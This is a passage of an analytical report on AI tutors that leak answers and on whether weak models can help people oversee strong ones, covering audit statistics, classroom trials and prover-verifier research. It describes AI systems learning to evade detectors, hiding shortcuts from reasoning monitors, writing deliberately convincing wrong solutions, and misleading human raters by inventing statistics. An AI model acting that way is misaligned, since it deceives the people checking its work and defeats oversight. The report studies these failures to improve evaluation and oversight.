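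| Tutor | Messages replaced | Flagged by a majority | Flagged by any judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no checks | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, rules | 503 | 11 | 254 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3.5, rules and a judge model | 505 | 14 | 248 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict checks | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 2.5, no checks | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.90 |
| Prewritten guidance only | – | 0 | 54 | 1.37 |

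The strict checks eliminated majority flags by replacing 97% of the messages, so the language model contributed very little, and the students would have been slightly better off with prewritten guidance from the start. The ordinary rules replaced at least 322 messages that the majority had not flagged. Some of those may have been leaks that the panel missed, but that is a lot of unflagged messages to replace in order to catch 181 flagged ones.

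Without any checks, the Gemini 2.5 tutor had about a tenth as many majority flags as the Gemini 3.5 tutor and was almost as helpful. The two tutors differed in both model and prompt, so it's unclear from this experiment which was responsible. Still, finding a tutor that rarely leaks answers seems better than replacing most of what a leaky one writes.

Students in real courses press tutors for answers, and a tutor that withholds the answer from a cooperative student may still give it to a persistent one. Kadir fixed the analysis in advance, then tested the full system on 480 new conversations in which students pressed for answers. The number of conversations flagged by a majority fell from 42 to 8, while the system replaced 336 of 800 messages and helpfulness fell by 0.19.

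Human raters found that checking reduced leaks by about half, compared with about four-fifths according to the judge models. A majority of the three raters found leaks in 27% of the original conversations and 13% of the checked versions. They also rated the checked versions 0.5 to 0.8 points less helpful on a five-point scale. One explanation for the smaller reduction in leaks is that the system's checks and the judge models detect similar leaks, so filtering removes those the judge models would have counted and leaves more of the others.

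### Training against a detector

The same problem can be worse in training because the teacher has thousands of chances to learn which leaks the detector misses. Suppose that 60 of 100 lessons leak the answer, 40 in ways the detector catches and 20 in ways it misses. After training, 5 of 100 leak in ways it catches and 45 in ways it misses. The measured leak rate has fallen from 40% to 5%, but the true rate has only fallen from 60% to 50%.

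The researchers couldn't detect this with the correction formula unless they measured the judge's sensitivity again. That sensitivity has fallen from 0.67 before training to 0.10, even though the judge hasn't changed.

Something similar may have happened to Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor. Penalties cut leakage by up to 24 points on their own measure, but on Macina and colleagues' measure the trained tutor leaked only 10 points less than the untrained model. We would expect this pattern if training mostly removed the leaks that the first judge could detect. However, Macina and colleagues used different instructions from those the tutor had trained on, and longer dialogues, which may have made it leak more.

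Google described a comparable effect in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During training, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is only an analogy, because that model was solving tasks, not teaching, and the penalty applied to its reasoning, not to a message for a student. But in both cases, training can change the text that the detector checks more than it changes the behaviour that researchers care about.

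The judge that evaluates a teacher should not be the one used to train it. If the teacher has learned to get leaks past that judge, the judge will give it a good score even when it leaks.

Using a different model to check for leaks doesn't always make the evaluation independent. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and tested with Gemma, but gave both the same definition of a leak. A teacher that had learned to ask a few questions before giving the answer could pass both judges' checks. In Kadir's study, one of the three models used for evaluation was also the system's own checker, and he acknowledges that this makes the evaluation less independent.

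Macina and colleagues trained with Qwen and kept Gemini's verdicts out of the reward, which is better. Even a separate judge loses some independence if researchers use its scores to choose which version of a teacher to keep. If they train ten versions and keep the one with the fewest detected leaks, they may have chosen the one whose leaks that judge is worst at detecting.

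## What do human checks add?

Judge models can miss the same problems, so researchers also need evidence from people. People can read a sample of hints and count the leaks, approve each message before a learner sees it, or serve as the learners. Only the last check shows whether the teaching works, but it is also the slowest.

### What an audit can establish

Hou and colleagues' audit of 100 hints found no leaks, but the true rate could still be above zero. If a share p of all hints leak the answer, a random sample of n hints contains no leaks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For 100 hints:

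(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The limit is therefore about 3%. To lower it to 1%, the auditors would need:

n = log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of hints leak the answer, auditors need to check a random sample of 299 hints and find no leaks. When a sample has no leaks, dividing 3 by the number of hints gives nearly the same upper limit on the leak rate. If the auditors find one leak, they need a larger sample to support the same claim.

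| Upper limit on the leak rate | Hints needed, no leaks found | Hints needed, one leak found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These figures assume that the auditors recognize every leak. If they catch only 70%, a clean sample of 100 gives a limit of 4.2% instead of 3%. The limit also applies only to what the auditors sampled. Because rare leaks in single messages add up over a lesson, a tutor's designer should sample whole lessons.

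### Agreeing on borderline hints

Annotators will easily agree about "The answer is 23." They are more likely to disagree about "Squaring both sides gives x² + 2 + 1/x² = 25", which leaves only a subtraction. Suppose two annotators read 100 hints and each marks 10 as leaks, but only 4 of those are the same. They agree on 88 hints, which sounds good until we notice that two people marking 10 hints each at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

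κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, the leak rate is 4% if both annotators must flag a leak and 16% if one flag is enough, so researchers should publish both figures.

More specific questions may help annotators agree. Two annotators who disagree about whether the squared equation is a leak can still agree that it completes the key step and leaves one subtraction to do. Researchers can then apply either *Sherpa*'s definition of a leak or Macina and colleagues' stricter one to the same labels.

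A small set of human labels can also calibrate a judge model, provided the annotators read some of the hints it passed. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 hints. People read 50 of the flagged hints and find 40 leaks, then read 200 of the others and find 6. The estimated number of leaks is:

1,000 × 40/50 + 9,000 × 6/200 = 800 + 270 = 1,070

The estimated leak rate is 10.7%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Reading 250 random hints would have given a standard error of about 2.0 points. The labels also suggest that the judge catches three-quarters of the leaks, but this figure is uncertain because it depends on the six leaks found among the unflagged hints. The annotators need to label a new sample after any further training of the teacher.

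### Approving every message

Human approval can stop leaks, while an audit measures them afterwards. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a classroom trial in which Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, tried this kind of approval. The seven-week trial in 2025 involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

Pupils got help when they answered the first question of a unit incorrectly. The platform gave 91 of them a pre-written hint about their mistake. For the other 74, before each session it randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Gemini model that Google had fine-tuned for teaching. LearnLM received the correct answer with instructions not to reveal it. A human tutor read each LearnLM draft and then sent, edited or replaced it.

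The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. They made 44.3% of their changes to adjust the pace, 33.6% to make a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% to adjust its tone, and none of these categories covers giving away too much.

Tutors intervened more often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. In one published example, LearnLM asks a pupil to explain why a correct answer is right, and the tutor replaces the question with the explanation. In another, LearnLM tells a pupil to check the x terms and asks, "What's 2x – 10x?" The tutor removes only an emoji, though a strict judge might object that the question leaves the pupil just one subtraction to do. Tutors therefore judge messages by their own sense of good teaching, and can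 reject a message that a leakage rule would allow or approve one that it would reject.

| Help | Correct on second try | Correct on first question of next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor's approval | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The next unit is a better test than the second try, because students made the second try at the same question straight after getting help. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next unit has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the advantage may not be real. Eedi's *Launched* calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions" and announces a larger, longer trial.

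The trial can't show what tutor approval contributed, because no pupil used LearnLM without it. In the safety audit, tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful, but they looked only among the drafts they had changed, so the count would miss any error a tutor had approved by mistake. Reading 299 of the 2,691 unchanged messages and finding no errors would have put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate among those messages.

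### What approval costs

After the trial, Google and Eedi ran a small simulation in which six tutors played pupils and six others helped them. With LearnLM's drafts, a tutor could handle 3.5 conversations at once instead of 2.3, but each conversation took longer. Estimated output rose from 35.4 to 41.2 sessions an hour, and the cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86, of which the model accounted for less than half a penny.

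At 41.2 sessions an hour, a tutor spends about 87 seconds on each, compared with 102 seconds when writing every message. A typical session in the trial had about eight turns. The tutor would have about 11 seconds per turn if all eight needed approval, or 22 if half were the pupil's and needed none. That may be enough time to notice "The answer is 23", but it leaves little time to judge how much of the problem is left to solve.

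A high approval rate could also mean that a tired tutor is approving almost everything, not that the drafts are good. Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania raises a similar worry about lesson materials in FutureEd's *From the Field*. After a trial with 193 schoolteachers in Turkey, he suggests that the teachers may be using AI output "with very minimal interaction". To test tutors, we could plant known leaks among the drafts and block any that they approve. If a tutor approves 8 of 20 planted leaks, a rough estimate is that 40% of real leaks get past that tutor.

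Tutors can also take a more active role by choosing among teaching strategies that an AI suggests. Langreo (2024) interviewed Susanna Loeb about one such tool, Tutor CoPilot, in *What Happens When an AI Assistant Helps the Tutor*. When the researchers first asked ChatGPT how an expert would respond to a pupil who thought that 10 − 7 was 5, it gave the answer. In a randomized trial of the finished tool, the share of pupils who showed mastery rose from 62% to 66%, and by 9 points among pupils of weaker tutors.

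A Stanford research brief, which Langreo (2026) summarizes in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, found the strongest results for tools like this. Adding human oversight to an AI tutor improved engagement but not achievement. This result doesn't show whether oversight reduced leaks, but it is a reason not to assume that human approval improves learning.

### What happened in a Turkish high school

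In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school could do once the help was gone. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem was similar to one they had practised, so the exam tested near transfer.

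The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice:

- **Textbook and notes**, with no AI.
- **GPT Base**, a chat with GPT-4, which had the problem and a request to tutor the pupil.
- **GPT Tutor**, the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on responding to them, all written by schoolteachers.

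The table adds the estimated effect of each AI tutor to the average score of the group without AI. The maximum score is 1.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. A reward based on practice scores would have favoured it over the textbook, even though its pupils learned less. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% with no detectable effect on exam scores (95% interval about −0.03 to +0.02), so its safeguards prevented most of the harm but brought little or no benefit.

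Pupils seem to have copied answers from GPT Base, even though it was often wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when asked each practice problem ten times. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT Base's arithmetic errors hurt their practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although pupils should have found arithmetic errors easier to spot. The logical errors could have misled pupils, but they did not detectably lower scores on the matching exam problems.

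The copying formula given earlier in the report produces a similar result. If pupils score 0.28 alone and GPT-4 is right 51% of the time, a practice score of 0.42 implies that they adopted its answer about 60% of the time. This estimate is rough because graders could give partial credit.

GPT Tutor withheld solutions from students, but unlike the other AI tutor, it also had the correct solutions and the schoolteachers' advice. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference in results between the two tutors came from withholding alone.

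Pupils were poor judges of their own learning, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the main result. Those who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better but hadn't.

### Trials from 2026

Newer trials show that access to answers doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Those allowed to use any AI tool scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later.

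The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast with the Turkish trial. The undergraduates mostly asked for explanations, such as what gene editing is, and could learn from the answers, whereas a pupil who copies the answer to a mathematics problem skips the practice. The 9% of AI users who had it write for them lost their advantage in essay quality a week later, but that is only about seven people if half the participants had access and 70% of those used it.

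Even complete solutions can help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), people who saw ChatGPT's worked solutions improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people without help. A rule that treats every worked solution as a failure would therefore reject some useful teaching.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with human tutors. It tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. People taught by AI gained 6.15 points more than the video group and 0.58 points less than those taught by humans. The gap between AI and human tutors was small enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence. Nobody spent the hour practising alone, so we can't tell how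 much the conversation itself added.

Human experts also compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and fixed rules scored their conversations for good teaching habits. Some models that did poorly on these measures still produced gains similar to those from human tutors, so expert approval of a lesson can't reliably replace testing the learner. But the test measured only immediate gains, and better teaching might matter more after a few months.

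Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, tested students without AI at the end of whole courses. Instructors designed the tools for their own classes, and exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer, but one instructor's tool kept answering discussion questions even after several changes to the prompt. The tools varied so much that the trial can't identify which features helped.

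Withholding answers can also make learning more stressful. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes a Cambridge experiment with 149 sixth-formers that compared human tutors with an AI tutor, both meant to guide without giving answers. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of those with a human tutor. The experiment didn't measure later learning, but the stress result is consistent with the LearnLM tutors' habit of stepping in when the questions went on too long.

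### Dividing the work

People are too slow to supply the reward during training. Macina and colleagues use 256 dialogues in each training step, so a set of lessons the size of *StudentBench*, which has 2,469 sessions, would last fewer than ten steps. Programs have to do the routine checking during and after training, using a text search for answers stated outright and a judge model for subtler leaks.

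Auditing the hints each time the teacher changes is affordable. Two annotators could each read 299 hints in about two and a half hours, at half a minute per hint. This would cost about £175 in total at the tutors' rate of £35 an hour. Approving every message in 10,000 sessions would cost about £8,600 at the simulation's rate, and the cost grows with use.

It makes sense to reserve human approval for a new tutor's first weeks, for younger pupils and for conversations that a program has marked as difficult. A person's sense of pace and tone is also most useful in these cases. A program can check the remaining messages before they go out, and annotators can read a random sample afterwards, including some that the program passed.

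Before wide release, a randomized trial should compare learners who use the tutor with learners who practice as usual. Both groups should take an exam with new problems and no help. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 400 learners in each group, and more if the trial assigns whole classes rather than individual learners. A second exam some weeks later would test whether the learning lasts.

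The trial can also improve the definition of a leak. If learners who see a worked step do as well on later exams as those who have to find it themselves, annotators and judge models have little reason to keep rejecting worked steps as leaks.

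## Do explanations that help a weak model also help people oversee a strong one?

A tutor has done its job if the learner can later solve problems alone. People who oversee a strong model have a different task, which is to decide whether its work is right. The argument that training on a weak model's success will help them has four premises:

1. People will be weaker than the models they oversee.
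2. A weak model can stand in for people during training.
3. Text that helps the weak model will also help people.
4. Help that leads to correct answers is honest help.

### When the answer is meant to be visible

Answer leakage is not a fault in oversight, because the reader's task is to check the answer. Here are two solutions to the algebra problem, where x + 1/x = 5:

- "Squaring both sides gives x² + 2 + 1/x² = 25, so the answer is 23."
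- "Squaring both sides gives x² + 1/x² = 25, so the answer is 25."

The wrong one looks simpler because it leaves out the 2. A reader who accepts both hasn't really checked either.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's experiment, defines checkability by two conditions. Completeness means that the strong model writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one written to fool it. Soundness alone isn't enough, because a verifier could achieve it by rejecting every solution, including the correct ones.

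### Are people the weaker party?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues expect future models to behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably. Oversight of such models is hard to test today because researchers need to know the right answers to score the people checking. Researchers usually handicap the checkers instead. For example, Kirchner and colleagues gave their readers 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school problem that most adults could solve unaided with a little more time.

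Short solutions help readers who are in a hurry, but readers who lack the background may need extra steps, so results from hurried readers may not carry over to them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that people may misjudge even a prescribed check, so a sound procedure can still lead to a wrong verdict.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues call the strong model the prover. The problems are grade-school mathematics with known answers. Training runs in rounds:

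1. The verifier reads correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role rewards incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. Both models return to their original state for the next round, but the verifier's training data now includes solutions from the earlier provers, including those that fooled it.

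The reward compares each solution's verifier score with the average for that problem. These scores are invented:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier gets no more reward than a wrong one, so the prover gains nothing by solving a problem in a way the verifier can't follow. When the researchers tried a reward that put correctness first, helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style that a very small model could tell them apart. The verifier may then have learned to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics.

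The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler with the reward in the table. In the problem about the girl's father, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. OpenAI shows an early sneaky solution that multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is all correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the question.

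### What people could check

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 people and collected nearly 16,000 judgments on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions from different stages of training. They dropped four people who did no better than chance.

When the researchers trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually made little sense, even when the answer was correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones. With the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at judging solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model had written before any of this training. The game therefore kept solutions legible while the model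 got better at mathematics, but it didn't make them easier to check than before.

The evidence about deliberate deception is weaker. People caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, which suggests that what fools a small verifier also fools people. But this finding comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

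### How weak can the stand-in be?

The game worked with verifiers that had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable. One published solution from that run, to the problem about a father's age, includes filler about "useful notations" and concludes that someone paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. The researchers can't rule out poor training settings as the cause of the problems at either extreme.

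If the range is real, a weak model can stand in for people only when the gap between it and the strong model is neither too small nor too large. Nobody knows where a person falls on this scale. A verifier that suits today's prover may also be too weak for a much stronger one.

Asking a strong model what people find difficult seems to work badly, though it would be simpler than using a small verifier. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* describes a study in which more than 20 models, including GPT-5, estimated how hard exam questions would be for people and misjudged where people struggle. A small verifier doesn't have to make this prediction because its own mistakes provide the signal, but those mistakes still need to resemble people's.

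They do in one respect. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments for and against an answer changed how plausible both people and models rated the answer. This makes a model a more realistic stand-in for a person, but it also means an argument that wrongly persuades the model may persuade people too.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues' game produced legible solutions, but they were less accurate than those from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the accuracies at about 60% with the game and 80% with correctness training, and this 20-point gap is known as the legibility tax. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of correctness training, which would put the starting accuracy at roughly 40%.

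Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out its solution and to explain it. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. They also acknowledged that they could have stopped correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, so it's unclear how much of the benefit required a game.

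Kim and Lee tested the two-model approach with a 7-billion-parameter Llama solver, a translator of the same size and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained with the game | 22.3% |

On 1,024 test problems, translation lowered accuracy by the equivalent of one correct answer. The comparison with the single prover probably makes the method look better than it is, because that prover lost far more accuracy than Kirchner and colleagues' prover did. Kim and Lee note that the single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another major cause of the loss.

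The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it's wrong, but it then loses reward if its translation is more convincing than average, which discourages it from making mistakes look correct. The translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. The tax almost disappeared, but we don't know whether the solutions were as legible as those produced when the tax was 20 points.

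A translation also might not show how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible explanation from an account of the model's actual reasoning. Someone checking a proof can ignore the difference, but it matters to someone looking for signs that a model is hiding its aims.

### Do people and weak models need the same text?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in models not trained for legibility. They cut off each of 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 models at many points and asked weak models to finish the problem. Reasoning scored higher on "transfer utility" the more often the weak models succeeded.

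Answer leakage is a problem here too, because reasoning that states the answer early will score well. When the researchers used only the text before the answer first appeared, the ranking of the 12 models changed fairly little (an average correlation of 0.84 with the original).

They report that more accurate models tend to write reasoning that transfers less well, with a correlation of −0.39. The pattern is less clear in their overall ranking of 12 models, where accuracy and transfer ranks have a correlation of only −0.17. The two most accurate models, both from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, came 11th and 9th for transfer, but the next two, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, came 1st and 3rd, so high accuracy evidently doesn't rule out reasoning that a weaker model can use.

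Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether complete solutions were right. In mathematics, when a model's reasoning had high transfer utility, the solutions the weak judges flagged were more likely to be wrong (for one judge, the correlation was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones). On graduate-level science questions, no such benefit remained once the researchers accounted for length. A reader can follow each step of a scientific argument without knowing whether its facts are true.

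No people took part in these tests, and there is reason to expect that they would respond differently from weak models. Longer reasoning transferred better to the weak models (a correlation of 0.68), but a model, unlike a person, can read 5,000 tokens without getting tired. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), found that training on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning improved models the most. People rated the same reasoning the hardest to predict and understand, and the most frustrating to read. They preferred reasoning generated by a simple algorithm, which improved the models least.

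That study is about text used as training data, so it is more relevant to Cetin and colleagues' teacher models than to a verifier reading a solution. But it shows that a model's improvement may not reliably indicate what people understand.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) report more encouraging results in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* They gave one model's reasoning to other models and measured whether those models reached the same answer. People tended to rank reasoning higher when it produced more agreement. But models can agree on a wrong answer, and people can prefer an explanation they can't check.

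In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025), 118 people planned how to solve problems with a model and then had to carry out the solutions without it. Models with better benchmark scores generally helped people more, but there were large exceptions, so people don't reliably learn more from a stronger model. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, 288 people predicted house prices with the help of machine learning models. People's later unaided predictions improved most after working with models whose decision rules were simple and visible. This suggests that people may benefit from less text than a weak model does.

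### When persuasion pays better than truth

The prover-verifier game uses known answers to decide which solutions to reward. When people oversee a model on a problem nobody has solved, there may be no known answer, and the reward would then have to depend on the verifier's approval. This is the main objection to the approach, because approval can rise without the work improving.

Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and its readers accept 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. They approve 66% of its work. If the model learns to write more persuasive wrong solutions, and readers accept 70% of them, approval rises to 82% while accuracy stays at 60%.

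When Kirchner and colleagues removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for its verifier score, the outcome was worse. They ended each round once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the bad solutions generally made it harder to exploit, but in a pilot test, people did not get significantly better at judging the prover's work.

The best-known evidence about people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model with a reward that imitates human judgments. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

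The table shows how often they misjudged the work overall, and how often they accepted it when it was wrong.

| Task and reward | Misjudged, before → after | Wrong work accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward specific to the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' work after training, although it was hardly more often correct. On the two-option story questions, the task-specific reward left people doing worse than chance. The trained model invented statistics and quoted selectively from the story. The programming model, whose reward required passing only two simple tests, wrote tangled programs that passed the tests people tried but failed others. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate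 and misled people far less often.

### A dispute about the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the story questions never received the story. The model being trained received only a short opening, which did not contain enough information to answer the question in about 87% of cases. In their rerun, it learned to choose the same answer letter almost every time. Since the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, the obvious way to raise its reward was to learn to sound convincing.

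They reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model that could read the whole story and reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human tests or rerun the other two versions. For the programs, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense code.

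Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also point out that many training systems shorten their inputs. A commenter objects that their paper presented the setup as ordinary training and didn't mention these restrictions.

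The critics are right that the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But oversight researchers worry about situations close to this one, where the judge lacks the information needed to tell true from false. Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that honest work can succeed when the judge and the model both have that information. When they removed the information again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, so a poorly informed judge doesn't always make a model less accurate.

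### Two defences against persuasion

Researchers can train a model on problems with known answers and hope that it keeps writing checkable solutions on other problems. Kirchner and colleagues expect training on varied subjects to help, but they used only one set of problems and didn't test other subjects. Roytburg and colleagues' rankings offer some support, because if a model's reasoning transferred well in one subject, it usually did in others (average correlation 0.81). However, good transfer didn't help weak judges with the science questions, so a consistent style may not be enough.

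Training against a sneaky prover is another defence, because it gives the verifier practice with mistakes that are meant to be hard to spot. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with newly trained sneaky provers, the verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. A verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute stayed vulnerable for several more rounds.

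These tests cover only a few kinds of attack, and training the sneaky prover also requires known answers, since its reward depends on the solution being wrong. The sneaky prover helps train the verifier, not the people who will read the solutions. People might benefit from similar practice, but participants in the main human study got none and were never told whether their judgments were right.

### Rewarding influence instead of approval

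The LessWrong post *Are two potentially simple techniques an example of Mencken's law?* suggests rewarding the strong model for improving a weaker model's solution instead of for gaining approval. If the weak model's draft gives x² + 1/x² as 25, the strong model gets no reward for praising it, but is rewarded if it points out the missing middle term and the weak model corrects its answer to 23.

Something still has to judge the revised answer. The author concedes that if the judge is biased or can be tricked, the strong model will learn to steer the weak one towards answers that exploit those flaws. They expect people to notice, because the weak model would have to either cooperate with the trick or fail to understand it. But the weak model is quite likely to fail to understand a trick, since the method relies on its being weak.

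A commenter thinks the idea shares the strengths and weaknesses of other oversight proposals, and adds that companies won't want to set aside their best model to improve a worse one. The author replies that the strong model is the one being trained. The commenter then agrees that the idea is worth testing, but thinks it suits a model fresh from pretraining better than one that is already deceptive. A deceptive model could help well whenever it expected someone to check the result, and mislead people only on problems that nobody could check.
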